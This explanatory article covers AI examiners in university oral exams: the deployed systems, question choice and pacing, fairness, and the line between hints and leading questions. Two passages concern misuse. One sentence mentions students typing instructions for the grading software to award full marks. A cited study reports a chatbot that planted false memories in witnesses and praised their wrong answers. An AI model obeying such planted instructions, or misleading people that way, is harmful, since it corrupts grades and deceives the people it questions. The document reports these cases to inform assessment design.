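# How an AI examiner should question, probe and judge students in oral exams

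## Oral exams and the AI systems that now conduct them

An oral exam, or viva (short for the Latin *viva voce*, "with the living voice"), is an exam in which an examiner questions a student in conversation and follows up on the answers. The subject may be a syllabus, a clinical case, or something the student has handed in, such as a thesis or a computer program. Since about 2024, a few university courses have used an AI examiner, which is software that asks the questions using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some AI examiners also score the answers, while in other courses a separate program or a member of staff does that.

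According to the International Center for Academic Integrity, Oxford and Cambridge were examining students orally, in Latin and in public, by the 16th century. Joughin (2010) writes in *A short guide to oral assessment* that oral exams dominated there until at least the 18th century, and many European countries still examine mainly orally. Elsewhere, oral exams survive in doctoral vivas, law students' mock hearings, and clinical exams for nurses and doctors.

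### What a conversation can show

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask the student to clarify an ambiguous answer or explain why they chose one method over another. Someone marking a written exam cannot ask, and has to guess what an ambiguous answer means. An oral examiner can also reword a question that the student has misread. Joughin describes examiners asking graduated questions until they find the limit of what the student knows. He suspects that orals are especially good at finding the upper limit, though he allows that students may simply prepare harder for them.

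This matters most when the student has handed in a finished product. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a 2021 study of introductory programming in which about a third of the students whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain their own code. A working program was weak evidence of understanding even before ChatGPT, and language models have weakened that evidence further.

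Joughin lists about as many drawbacks of oral exams as reasons to use them. Nerves can hide what a student knows. The examiner knows who the student is, so dress, gender or ethnicity may affect the mark. The examiner can also mistake an articulate student for a knowledgeable one.

### Why large courses gave orals up

The main reason is time, because examiners' hours grow in proportion to enrolment. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a report of twenty hours spent examining forty students in one exam week. For the exams in Linn's *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days* (2026), the live conversations alone took 23 hours, according to the Reboot Foundation's *Using AI to Bring Back Oral Exams and Deepen Critical Thinking* (2026). Sarne and colleagues describe a computing course of 628 students in which 21 staff gave every student two five-minute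 orals. This took about 180 staff hours, of which the conversations would account for roughly 105.

Oral exams add less staff time than they seem to, because essays also take time to mark. In the University of Sydney's *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM*, staff estimate that a 3,000-word report takes 15 minutes or more to mark and that a ten-minute conversation covers similar material. For an experienced team, they say, the two can cost about the same. But a marker can read reports alone and at any hour, while the Sydney orals needed a large room with three or four conversation stations, someone to manage the flow of students, and sessions of four to five hours a day on seven days.

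The other difficulty is consistency. Challen and Zilles point out that every student inevitably gets a slightly different exam, and that the usual remedy, a tight script, removes much of the flexibility that makes oral exams worth holding.

### Four terms from educational measurement

The *construct* is the knowledge or skill that the examiner wants to measure. Examiners can easily leave it vague in a viva, because the student has to speak whatever the subject. *Assessing thinking and understanding*, from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, discusses a geography oral for low-achieving pupils. The construct there is geography and speech is only the medium, whereas in a foreign-language oral the construct is speech itself. Harder cases fall between these two. Joughin describes a final-year marketing viva in Australia whose examiners score appearance, body language and confidence alongside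 knowledge of the subject. Scoring those traits is defensible if the construct is readiness to face a client, but hard to defend if the construct is marketing theory.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* means differences in scores that come from something other than what the exam is meant to measure. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of students who stammer, who lose marks when an examiner grades fluency rather than understanding. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (Mikhelson, 2026) argues that face-to-face oral exams often measure public speaking and composure under stress instead of knowledge. If students type their answers, accent and stammering no longer affect their scores, but typing speed does.

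*Reliability* is how far a score would stay the same if the incidental conditions of the exam changed. Joughin asks whether the same student would have done as well with another case, other follow-up questions, another examiner, or the same examiner after a long run of candidates. Challen and Zilles cite a study of the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

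*Validity* is how far the scores support the conclusion that people draw from them. Suppose a department uses a ten-minute viva to certify that students understand their dissertations, but the examiner asks only about the opening chapter. Even if the marks were perfectly repeatable, they would not show that students understood the whole dissertation. Agreement between examiners does not establish validity either, since two examiners who both favour confident speakers will agree with each other and make the same mistake. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, make the same point about language models that grade, where consistency among the models does not show that the grades reflect competence.

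### What makes a human viva sound

In 1998 Joughin proposed six dimensions for describing any oral assessment, and his later guide uses them as planning questions. They cover what the examiner is assessing, how much the examiner and student interact, how closely the task resembles real practice, how far the exam follows a fixed structure, who assesses, and whether speech stands alone or accompanies something written or made.

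The most awkward trade-off is how structured to make the exam. Joughin writes that a predictable set of questions raises reliability and calms students, but that too much predictability removes the probing. Mikhelson goes further and calls the demand for identical questions a fallacy, since adaptive tests such as the GMAT, the business-school admissions test, give candidates different questions but hold them to the same standard. The analogy is only partly sound, because publishers of adaptive tests estimate each question's difficulty from many earlier candidates' answers. An examiner who invents a follow-up on the spot, human or machine, has no such estimate.

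To make oral exams more reliable, Joughin recommends asking more questions, using several cases, writing explicit criteria, training the examiners and recording everything. He also cites a study in which postgraduate medical examiners tended to form an early impression of the candidate and then use the remaining questions to confirm or overturn it.

Postgraduate medicine has split over oral exams, which can help decide whether a doctor qualifies as a specialist. Most US boards dropped them around 1970 on evidence that they added little to the evaluation, according to a commentator quoted in *Oral examination* (Davis and Karunathilake, 2005). Britain and Canada kept them. *Oral assessment and postgraduate medical examinations* (Memon, Joughin and Memon, 2010) reviewed the practice and raised concerns about its validity, reliability and fairness, especially for doctors who had trained abroad.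 It proposed 15 conditions under which an oral exam would meet all three standards.

Nallaya, Gentili and colleagues (2024) reached a similarly conditional answer for higher education in *The validity, reliability, academic integrity and integration of oral assessments*. They screened 2,657 articles, kept 17, and concluded that validity, reliability and protection against cheating all depend on whether staff design, scaffold and implement the exam well. Seventeen studies is a thin base, and the conclusion depends heavily on what "well" means. Neither review shows that oral exams are sound in general, so a department has to make the case for its own.

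### Why they came back

Gecker (2026) reports in *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’* that some US colleges turned to oral exams during the pandemic because they worried about online cheating, and that interest has grown since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Surveys that Sarne and colleagues cite found that 88% of UK undergraduates used generative AI for help with assessments in 2025, and 94% in 2026. Much of that use is legitimate. A Cornell University study of more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities found that 37% used generative AI at least monthly and 9% reported cheating with it (Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*). But an instructor cannot tell from a polished essay whether its writer cheated. Ipeirotis and Rizakos, who taught a course on AI product management at New York University's Stern School of Business, received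 thoughtful project analyses from students who often could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class.

Some universities and business schools have adopted oral exams. Gecker reports that teachers of a 70-student biomedical engineering class at Cornell now grade 20-minute oral defences of problem sets instead of the written work, and that another engineering course there gives each of its 180 students a four-minute mock interview. Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania train staff to run oral exams. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) describes the same shift at European business schools.

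In November 2026 England's regulator, the Office for Students, flagged some of the sector's assessments as "not fit for purpose", according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), whose headline quotes one provost's reply. *The Guardian* summarised the regulator's advice as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, quotes that summary and argues that the advice does not mean scrapping coursework. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, worry that universities will reward eloquence without developing it. These reports cover individual schools and a debate, and do not give the share of courses that now use oral exams.

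Reviving oral exams in large courses brings back the problem of how many staff hours they take. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that with 200 students or more, the realistic alternative to an AI oral is usually no oral, so the fair comparison is with written work alone. That depends on staffing. The 628-student course used human examiners, though it needed 21 of them and limited each conversation to five minutes.

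### Five systems in use

Published descriptions exist for at least five AI examiners that have questioned real students. Ray Hung developed one of the earliest, Socratic Mind, as a master's student at Georgia Tech, and the Reboot Foundation reports a 2025 pilot there with 2,000 students. Instructors write the opening questions, the desired answers and the rubrics (the written criteria for judging answers). The software then adapts its follow-up questions until it detects a satisfactory grasp of the concept. The paper *Socratic Mind* (Lee, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use in an online introductory computing course, where it offered students three points of extra credit.

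| System | Mode | Stakes | Who questions | Who grades | What people do | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Stern: Ipeirotis and Rizakos | Voice | Final exam | Voice agents, working from a description of the student's project and a case from the course | Three language models; one of them then writes the final grade | Write questions and rubric; audit exams on which the models disagree | 36 and 37 students; $0.29 and $0.96 per exam for grading |
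| Illinois: Challen and Zilles | Typed | Ungraded practice, plus a proctored pilot | An interviewer program, on guidance from a hidden evaluator program | The hidden evaluator | Write the rubric; can review and override | 11 students, 41 attempts; median $0.27 per attempt |
| Northwestern: Mikhelson | Typed, with whiteboard and code editor | Course exams, including a compulsory defence of a written critique | One AI examiner, within topics and levels that the instructor sets | A language model, after the instructor has calibrated it | Score sample answers, review transcripts, override, decide appeals | Three courses; 98 survey responses |
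| Bar-Ilan: Sarne and colleagues | Typed | Grade of record (it counts towards the course) | An examiner program, working from lines of the student's own code | One program scores the transcript, another the code; a fixed formula combines them | Remove unfair topics, sample the video, decide appeals | 247 students, 546 sittings; at most $1.37 per sitting on average |
| Georgia Tech: Lee and colleagues | Typed or spoken | Optional extra credit | Socratic Mind, from the instructor's opening questions | The software gives feedback; staff graded an earlier pilot by hand | Write questions, model answers and rubrics | 579 students assigned, 171 analysed |

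Joughin's definition of an oral exam requires speech, so it excludes the typed exams. Sarne and colleagues still call theirs oral because the student defends their own work in dialogue, while Challen and Zilles prefer "chat-based exams". The typed versions still include follow-up questions.

The designers mostly split the work among several programs. At Illinois, the interviewer works without the rubric or the reference answers so that it cannot leak them. At Bar-Ilan, an Israeli university, the program that scores the conversation has no direct access to the submitted code, and the program that scores the code never receives the conversation. Sarne and colleagues feared that tidy code would otherwise inflate the oral score and that a fluent defence would inflate the code score. A fixed formula then weights the conversation at three quarters of the final grade and the code at one quarter.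 During the exam at NYU, separate agents check the student's identity, discuss the project and discuss the case.

The exams also differ in length and setting. NYU's exams averaged 22 minutes in the first cohort and 30 in the second. Students took them wherever they liked and recorded themselves. Bar-Ilan students answered three questions in 16 minutes, in an unattended room with cameras. The clock stopped while the software wrote the next question.

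The dollar figures cover little besides computing, and they are not quite comparable. NYU's grading costs leave out speech, because a $99 monthly subscription covered it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute graded exam would cost about $3.40 once the subscription's allowance ran out. At that rate, examining 1,000 students would cost about $3,400, compared with roughly $25,000 for two human graders. Their projection omits the time people spend auditing, which they did not measure, and the four to eight hours it took to write a new exam and rubric. Bar-Ilan spent at most about $750 on models for 546 sittings, but its staff also vetted the machine-generated topics, watched samples of the recordings and read the appeals. Northwestern's design requires the most work from the instructor, who has to score 20 ambiguous answers and check 15 more before the software may grade the class.

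In all of these systems, the examiner has to make decisions while the student waits. It must choose the next question and its difficulty, and word it without giving away the answer. It must judge whether a silent student is thinking or stuck. When an answer is half right, it can probe, hint or move on. Students may ask it to repeat or replace a question, or object that the question is wrong. Some will need more time or another language, and some will panic. Others will read out text from a chatbot, or type instructions for the software to award full marks. The examiner also has to decide when it has heard enough.

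## Choosing, wording and pacing the questions

An examiner has to pick a topic, turn it into a question, repeat the question if the student asks, and wait while the student thinks. The first NYU cohort's exams in autumn 2025 went wrong at all four steps. Ipeirotis and Rizakos counted several of the failures and changed the software before the second cohort's exams in spring 2026, so the two cohorts allow a rough before-and-after comparison.

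### Drawing the topic

The NYU exam ended with a discussion of one of eight cases from the course. In autumn 2025 the instructors listed all eight in the model's prompt and told it to pick one at random, to vary its picks, and not to default to the first or last item. Over the first six days the model picked the same case, Zillow's home-buying programme, in 6 of 7 exams. If all eight cases had been equally likely, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 5,000 attempts. The instructors then deleted the Zillow case. Over the next two days the model picked predictive policing in 14 of 22 exams, when random choice would have given about three.

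Telling the model to vary its picks was unlikely to work, because each exam was a separate conversation. Nobody could have spotted the bias from a single transcript. The bias matters because an early candidate can tell a later one which case to prepare. For the second cohort, ordinary code drew a random number and looked up the matching case. All eight cases came up, and the most common went to 8 of the 37 students. NYU Stern now offers the system to instructors elsewhere, and more than 1,000 students have taken an exam on it. The current version fixes each student's topics when it generates the exam link.

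At Bar-Ilan, staff vet the topics before code draws from them. Sarne and colleagues report that staff first decide, once per course, what kinds of thing are worth asking about. For operating systems they chose six, including design choices, error handling and how the files interact. The system then generates topics for each assignment, and staff strike out any that would be unfair at that point in the semester, that the assignment did not require, that a student could answer from the instructions alone, or that would take more than about five minutes to answer. They removed about 15% of the topics. The review took two to three hours per exercise, whatever the size of the class.

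During the exam, code that doesn't use a language model offers the examiner a short list of topics from this pool. It spreads the topics across files and kinds of question and excludes repeats. For the first question, the examiner always chooses between two topics of medium difficulty. After each answer, it scores the student's understanding from 1 to 5. As a guide, a score of 4 or more raises the next question's difficulty by one level, 2.5 or less lowers it by one, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The examiner chooses the level, then one of two topics at that level. This lets it respond to the student but prevents it from favouring the same topic across the whole class.

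### From topic to question

A Bar-Ilan topic specifies the files, a focus, the kind of question, a difficulty level and what the examiner should probe, but not the wording of the question. For example, one topic covers the line that splits a program into four child processes, with a note that the examiner should find out whether the student's code checks for failure there. The examiner writes the question with the student's code in view, quoting the student's function names, while the screen scrolls to the line and highlights it.

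In one exam the examiner asked why a student had left a signal-handling function empty and printed the results somewhere else. The student could not have answered from lecture notes, because the question was about a decision in that particular program. The examiner can also ask what the code would do with a different input. If the examiner notices a flaw in the code, it may drop the planned topic and ask the student to explain it.

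The NYU examiner had much less material to work from. It was given a short summary of each team's project and could not open the slides or code, so it had little information for distinguishing one team member's work from another's. Ipeirotis and Rizakos would like a later version to pick out a figure on a particular slide and ask how the student checked it. When students have submitted work, an examiner that can read it is worth the extra engineering.

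### One question at a time

The first NYU cohort complained most about *question stacking*, asking two or more questions in one turn. In one turn the examiner asked who the product's user was, what decision that person would make differently, what the main success metric was, and which other metric might get worse. The student has to remember all four questions while answering the first. If they answer only two, the transcript does not show whether they couldn't answer the others or just forgot them.

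Ipeirotis and Rizakos had already instructed the model never to ask two questions in the same turn, but it still asked more than one in 191 of 612 question turns (31%). For the second cohort, they added a check in code that detects these turns and has the model rewrite them with one question. The rate fell to 122 of 1,115 turns (11%), and the share of turns with three or more questions fell from 2.9% to 0.3%.

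Some exams were much worse than the average. In the worst one of the second cohort, 39% of the question turns were still stacked, down from 85% in the worst of the first. The share of surveyed students who found the questions clear rose from 33% to 78%, but the examiner's voice and its silence limit had also changed, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to the check.

When the examiner still asked a question with several parts, the graders had instructions to mark only the parts the student had answered. This protects students from the examiner's mistake, but it also lets them answer only the easiest part.

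Asking one question at a time matters less on a screen. One Bar-Ilan question asked which values a function clears and why the program needs to clear them, which the NYU check might well count as two questions. This does little harm, because the student can reread the question and both halves concern the same few lines. In speech, the examiner should ask one question and save the second for a follow-up. In NYU Stern's sample exam, recorded with a synthetic student voice, the student suggests comparing patients who received a phone call with similar patients who did not, and the examiner asks only what could make the comparison misleading.

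Ipeirotis and Rizakos also told the model not to read out lists of options, which are hard to remember when heard. If a student objected to being asked too many questions, the model was to apologise briefly and repeat only the first.

### Repeating a question

When NYU students asked to hear a question again, the examiner tended to paraphrase it, and the paraphrase was sometimes a different question. A student halfway through planning an answer then had to start over. Language models learn to rephrase as a way of being helpful, but this is the wrong response here because a student who asks for a repeat has usually missed some words or wants to check them.

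Ipeirotis and Rizakos instructed the model to repeat the exact question unless the student said they did not understand it. Paraphrasing became less common but did not stop, and it is the only failure on their list for which they report changing only the instructions. It looks easy to fix in code, because the software already holds the text of the last question and a "repeat" button could replay it without the model. In a typed exam, the question stays on the screen.

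When a student says "I don't understand", the examiner has to reword the question, and the new wording may act as a hint that makes the answer easier to reach.

### Silence and the clock

The voice platform NYU used had a default silence limit of five seconds, after which it treated the silence as a problem with the call. Students who were working out an answer heard the examiner ask whether they were still there. The instructions told the model to wait ten seconds before asking, but this made no difference because the platform's timer controlled when the model could speak.

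For the second cohort the limit went up to 15 seconds. The interruptions continued, and students said the check-ins raised their stress while they were trying to think. The share who felt they had enough time to think rose only from 40% to 56%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos now plan to use 30 seconds. That should help, but nobody has yet reported results at 30 seconds, and with any fixed limit the examiner is still guessing why a student is silent. A "still thinking" button would let students tell the examiner that they need more time.

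Typed exams avoid this problem but still need a time limit. Bar-Ilan allowed 16 minutes, which was enough for most students. On each of the three exercises, at least half the students had five minutes or more left when the third question appeared. Time ran out in 47 of 461 sittings (about 10%), mostly for students who had spent longer on the first two questions. In 45 of those 47, the student was still typing, and the system graded the unfinished text. In Mikhelson's exam at Northwestern, a student who overruns the target time for a topic sees a warning but can keep going.

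The examiner also needs a rule for when an answer is over. At Bar-Ilan, the examiner may ask once more if a student submits nothing or something unrelated to the question. It grades any real attempt, even a wrong one, without asking again. Students may swap one question per exam for another of the same difficulty. These limits are sensible because they prevent the examiner from asking repeatedly until a weak student stumbles on the answer, and students from trading questions until they get an easy one.

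### Whether different questions are fair

Students in the second NYU cohort complained more than those in the first that adaptive questioning was unfair, and wanted the exam to be equally difficult for everyone. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the complaint was about how the exam was run, not about the grades, because only two students asked for a regrade, both in the first cohort. This is weak evidence, because students can find marking errors in their own transcripts but can't see whether a classmate had an easier question.

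Mikhelson's reply is the comparison with adaptive tests such as the GMAT, but those tests, as noted earlier, use questions of known difficulty. The way they calculate a score shows why that matters. In the simplest model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the candidate's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

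When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. So a candidate who gets half of a set of questions right at difficulty 1 receives a higher score than one who gets half right at difficulty −1, even though both have the same number of correct answers. The calculation needs a difficulty value *d* for every question, and a question an AI examiner has just composed does not have one.

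Bar-Ilan's system labelled each topic easy, medium or hard before any student had answered. These labels affect the grade, because a student who reaches a hard question can earn a higher range of marks for equally good answers. If a "medium" topic is in fact very hard, the students who draw it score lower on it and are less likely to move up to a harder question. Similarly, if the examiner scores a first answer too low, the grading program can later correct the score, but the student will already have had an easier second question.

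Mikhelson's other safeguard is to hold every student to the same standard. The software classifies each answer by how well it connects the relevant facts, using the same five-level scale for every question. An answer to a pure recall question cannot reach the top two levels, so harder kinds of question carry more points. Two questions of the same kind can still differ a great deal in difficulty, and the scheme does not measure that difference.

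It is still unclear how much luck affects a student's score. At Bar-Ilan, students' scores on two oral exams correlated at only 0.31, where 1 would mean that both exams ranked the students identically. Scores on two short orals run by human examiners on another course correlated about as weakly, at 0.34. Some of the variation at Bar-Ilan may not be luck, because the exams were about three weeks apart and covered different programs, and some students will have understood one program better than the other.

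Retakes come closer to a direct comparison, because they cover the same exercise with newly drawn questions. Across 58 retakes, score changes ranged from a 20-point loss to a 38-point gain, with a median gain of 11 points. But most of these students were unhappy with a low first score, and they had time to study before the retake.

### What would make exams comparable

Equal coverage is the easiest part to arrange. In Mikhelson's more structured mode, the instructor draws up a grid of topics and levels and sets a maximum number of points for each cell. In the economics example, extra recall answers on supply and demand cannot make up for a missing application question on market failure. Bar-Ilan gives all students the same number of questions and, except for those entitled to extra time, the same amount of time. The first NYU cohort's exams ran from 9 to 41 minutes, but the longer ones did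 not earn higher marks, and the shortest received the top score.

Estimating difficulty takes more work, but a large course could do it for topics, if not for individual questions. Bar-Ilan's third exercise drew on 20 topics across 216 sittings of three questions each, or roughly 30 answers per topic. That is few by the standards of commercial testing, and the wording varied from student to student, but it would be enough to reveal a "medium" topic that nearly everyone failed. Staff could then relabel the topic or adjust the affected marks.

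Opening every exam with the same topic would also make it easier to compare students before their questions diverge. The topic could leak, but at Bar-Ilan later students did not score higher overall, even though every student in the second half of each exercise got at least one topic that someone had already had. Questions about a student's own code are probably hard to pass on. The result is only an average, though, and it could hide a small advantage from leaks if weaker students tended to book later slots.

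Publishing the topics for everyone would remove that advantage. In its guidance on oral exams, Notre Dame advises instructors to decide beforehand whether to give students the questions or just the topics, and considers it more inclusive to provide some material in advance. An AI examiner that composes its questions during the exam can share only the topics in advance.

Sarne and colleagues propose the most informative test, examining the same students twice on the same work with newly drawn questions each time. Differences between the two scores would then come mainly from the exam rather than the material. They also suggest rewording a question, or reordering a fixed set, to see how much the score changes. Until someone runs these studies, a course should not base an important grade on one short sitting. At Bar-Ilan, the average of two sittings had a correlation of 0.47 with students' grades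 across their degree, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for single sittings.

### A randomised experiment from hiring

None of the university deployments randomly assigned students to a human or an AI examiner. The closest evidence comes from job interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose.

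Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics in a set order and let them tailor the follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse. Judging by the transcripts, the AI appears to have followed the guide slightly better, since 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for covering the required topics, compared with 39% of the human ones. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026)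 describe the AI interviews as more consistent across applicants while still responding to each person, a combination that oral examiners have long struggled to achieve.

Recruiters scored their own interviews in the human group, but in the AI group they scored interviews conducted by the AI, and they knew which were which. They gave the AI interviews higher scores, so some of the extra offers may reflect this change of role rather than better questions. Leniency alone would probably have produced worse hires, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment subsidiary of the company's parent group after the study ended.

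Examiners have to draw out understanding, which is harder than what these interviews required. Most of the 14 topics concerned facts that applicants already knew about themselves, such as their work history and preferred shifts, and speaking well was part of the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that a fluent conversation can still contain irrelevant questions or reward a style of speaking that has nothing to do with the work. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. For exams, the experiment supports questioning from a common list of topics much more than it supports follow-ups that the examiner invents to test how deeply a student understands.

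Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. But 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. A recruiter with a steady supply of applicants can tolerate these losses. At the same rates, a course of 1,000 students would have about 50 refusals and 70 exams with technical problems, so a university needs a human examiner in reserve and a way to resume interrupted exams. If a call drops, NYU Stern's current system restarts at the first topic the student had not finished and does not count this as another attempt.

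## Leading questions, hints and credit

A careless follow-up can spoil a good question. If a student hesitates and the examiner supplies part of the answer, the transcript will contain a correct statement that the student might not have made alone. A *leading question* has this effect because its wording supplies or suggests the answer. Examiners still have to follow up, and a fair follow-up may differ from a leading one by only a few words.

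### Six ways to follow up

Suppose an economics examiner asks what happens in the wheat market if the government sets a minimum price above the market price. The student correctly says that some wheat would go unsold, but does not explain that farmers would offer more wheat at the higher price and buyers would want less. The examiner could continue in several ways.

| Follow-up | Example | What the wording gives away |
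|---|---|---|
| Neutral probe | "How did you reach that conclusion?" | Nothing, if the examiner also asks it after wrong answers |
| Clarification | "What do you mean by 'unsold'?" | Nothing about the reason |
| Hint | "Think about how farmers respond to a higher price." | Where to look |
| Leading question | "That's because farmers grow more and people buy less, isn't it?" | The whole reason, so the student only has to agree |
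| Challenge to a correct answer | "Couldn't farmers just cut the price until it sold?" | Nothing, because it suggests a wrong answer (the law forbids the lower price) |
| False premise | "How would bakers cope with the shortage this causes?" | A mistake, because the policy causes a surplus |

A challenge and a false premise both present the student with a wrong idea, but a challenge invites the student to argue. With a false premise, the student has to notice the mistake and then contradict the examiner, which a nervous student may not dare to do. To test the point, an examiner can attribute the claim to someone else: "A newspaper says this policy will cause a shortage. Is it right?"

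The timing of a question can be a hint, even when its wording is neutral. If the examiner asks "Are you sure?" only after mistakes, students will learn to change their answer whenever they hear it. The examiner therefore has to probe and challenge right answers too.

### Evidence from courts and witness interviews

*Rule 611* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) discourages lawyers from asking their own witnesses leading questions, but ordinarily allows such questions when they cross-examine the other side's witnesses. The drafters' notes recognise exceptions for a lawyer's own witnesses, such as when the witness is a child, an adult with communication problems or someone who can remember nothing further.

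The distinction makes sense because a friendly witness is likely to follow the lawyer's cues, while a hostile one will resist them. A student is more like the friendly witness, since the student wants to give the right answer and assumes the examiner knows it. But exams need a stricter rule than courts in one respect, because a true answer is useful to a court even if the lawyer had to coax it out, whereas a coaxed answer in an exam doesn't show whether the student knew it.

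The College of Policing's *Non-leading approach to questioning* (2020) draws on 20 studies, which found on balance that misleading questions can cause witnesses to report things they never saw. It advises officers to ask "What was the person wearing?" rather than "Was the person wearing a baseball cap?", and to avoid replying "Right", which may sound like approval, or "Really?", which may sound like doubt. In five laboratory experiments, witnesses who were led to believe that others had contradicted them changed their accounts when questioned again, often for the worse. An AI examiner that challenges a correct answer runs a similar risk, so it should offer an argument the student can answer, without suggesting that the student is wrong.

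Chatbots can strengthen these effects. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes a chatbot that asked witnesses misleading questions and confirmed their answers. In one exchange, it falsely implied that robbers had arrived by car, then told the witness, "Your answer is correct." The chatbot produced nearly three times as many false memories as the control condition, and about 1.7 times as many as a survey with misleading questions. Remembering a robbery is different from understanding economics, so these figures do not carry over to exams. But an AI examiner could easily build an error into a question and then praise the student for accepting it.

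### Guidance for human examiners

Examiners often have vaguer rules than lawyers or police officers. *Improving oral assessment implementation*, from the Australian educational research organisation ACER, reports considerable uncertainty among examiners at specialist medical colleges about which prompts they may use. In 2020, ACER researchers Jacob Pearce and Neville Chiavaroli published a classification of prompts, which Queen Mary University of London quotes at length in its guidance. They list five kinds, from least to most intrusive: reading out the scripted task, repeating information, asking for clarification, probing, and leading.

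Pearce and Chiavaroli advise against leading prompts in most high-stakes exams, and also against vague prompts such as "What else?", because these tend to turn the exam into a guessing game. They also show that a request for clarification can easily become a cue. "Can you be more specific?" asks candidates to explain themselves, while "What type exactly?" suggests that the examiner is waiting for a different answer. Probing questions will differ between candidates, but the manner and amount of probing should be equivalent, and examiners should keep a "poker face" throughout.

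Other guidance allows more help. Charles Sturt University's *Supporting markers in handling common assessment problems* treats prompting as integral to oral exams and suggests narrowing the focus for a student who goes blank, which is a hint. SGSSS, a Scottish graduate school for the social sciences, tells doctoral examiners to praise good answers and break a question down if the candidate struggles. Uneven help does less harm in a doctoral viva because the result is usually a decision about one thesis, not a mark that ranks candidates. Trinity Laban, a London conservatoire, has stricter guidance for cases of suspected misconduct. Its *Academic Misconduct Viva Voce Guidance for Staff* (2025) tells staff to ask open questions and not to interrupt students or guide their answers.

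Charles Sturt's advice on contradictions would suit an AI examiner under any of these policies. The assessor repeats the student's two conflicting statements and asks how they fit together. This adds no content and does not reveal which statement is wrong. If a student asks what a term means, the assessor first checks whether knowing the definition is part of the assessment.

### No hints, or graduated hints

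The best reason to ban hints is to treat students equally. *Assessing thinking and understanding* describes a 1999 geography oral in which teachers could prompt as they saw fit. In a survey, 88% of them said they gave prompts. In transcripts from 12 teachers, 10 asked for more information, but from only 25 of the 43 students. When one student answered that Asia had the largest area of rainforest, the teacher said, "Have another look at the map." The student changed the answer to Latin America. The prompt revealed that the first answer was wrong and where to find the right one.

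About three quarters of the teachers tried to allow for their prompting when they marked, but the mark scheme did not tell them how. One wrote, "I wasn't sure how much was allowable." An AI examiner can apply a policy more evenly than dozens of teachers, but if it makes up its own hints, some students will still get more help than others. A ban on hints is also easier to check, because any hint in the transcript breaks the rule.

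The case for graduated hints comes from *dynamic assessment*, a tradition based on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work. It measures what learners can do with help as well as what they can do alone. Suppose two students fail to explain the unsold wheat. One succeeds after a single hint, while the other still can't do it after a full explanation. An exam without hints gives both students zero and misses this difference. It may also fail to show whether a student who has forgotten a formula could have used it.

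Whether the examiner gives hints should depend on what the exam is meant to measure. A nursing exam that certifies recall of emergency drug doses should not give hints about the doses. In an engineering exam on using a formula that engineers normally look up, withholding the formula would mostly test memory. Even in an exam without hints, the examiner could supply a missing fact after the student has lost the marks for it, so that the student can attempt the next question. The student should then earn credit only for using the fact.

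### Mikhelson's ladder

Mikhelson's exam at Northwestern gives increasingly specific hints in a fixed order. If a student wrongly said that the minimum price would cause a shortage of wheat, the four steps might go like this:

1. **General nudge:** "Have another look at your starting assumption."
2. **Specific cue:** "Consider how farmers respond to a higher price."
3. **Targeted scaffold:** "Farmers now offer more and buyers want less. Which amount is larger?"
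4. **Direct instruction:** "Farmers offer more than buyers want, so there is a surplus. Let's go on from there."

Even from the nudge, the student learns that something is wrong. Because the hints come in a fixed order, their number also indicates roughly how strong they were. But the model writes the hints during the exam, so one student's specific cue may reveal as much as another's targeted scaffold. Staff could reduce this variation by writing the hints in advance, along with the topics.

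More than 80% of the students Mikhelson surveyed agreed that the AI understood their typed answers and pushed them appropriately when the answers were incomplete. One student who had forgotten the formula for moment of inertia worked it out after the examiner showed the units. Another said the examiner asked smaller questions "leading up to the main question until I understood." This is good teaching, but whoever grades the exam then has to separate what the student already knew from what the examiner taught.

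Mikhelson does this by discounting the points for each answer:

P = γₖ × V

*V* is the base value, which rises with the level of the question and the quality of the answer. The number of hints is *k*, and γₖ (gamma) is the discount for that many hints. His illustrative discounts are 1.0 for no hints, 0.8 for one and 0 for four, when the examiner has supplied the answer. Suppose a student answers three questions, each with a base value of 10 points:

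- With no hints, the student earns 10 × 1.0 = 10 points.
- With one hint, the student earns 10 × 0.8 = 8 points.
- With four hints, the student earns 10 × 0 = 0 points.

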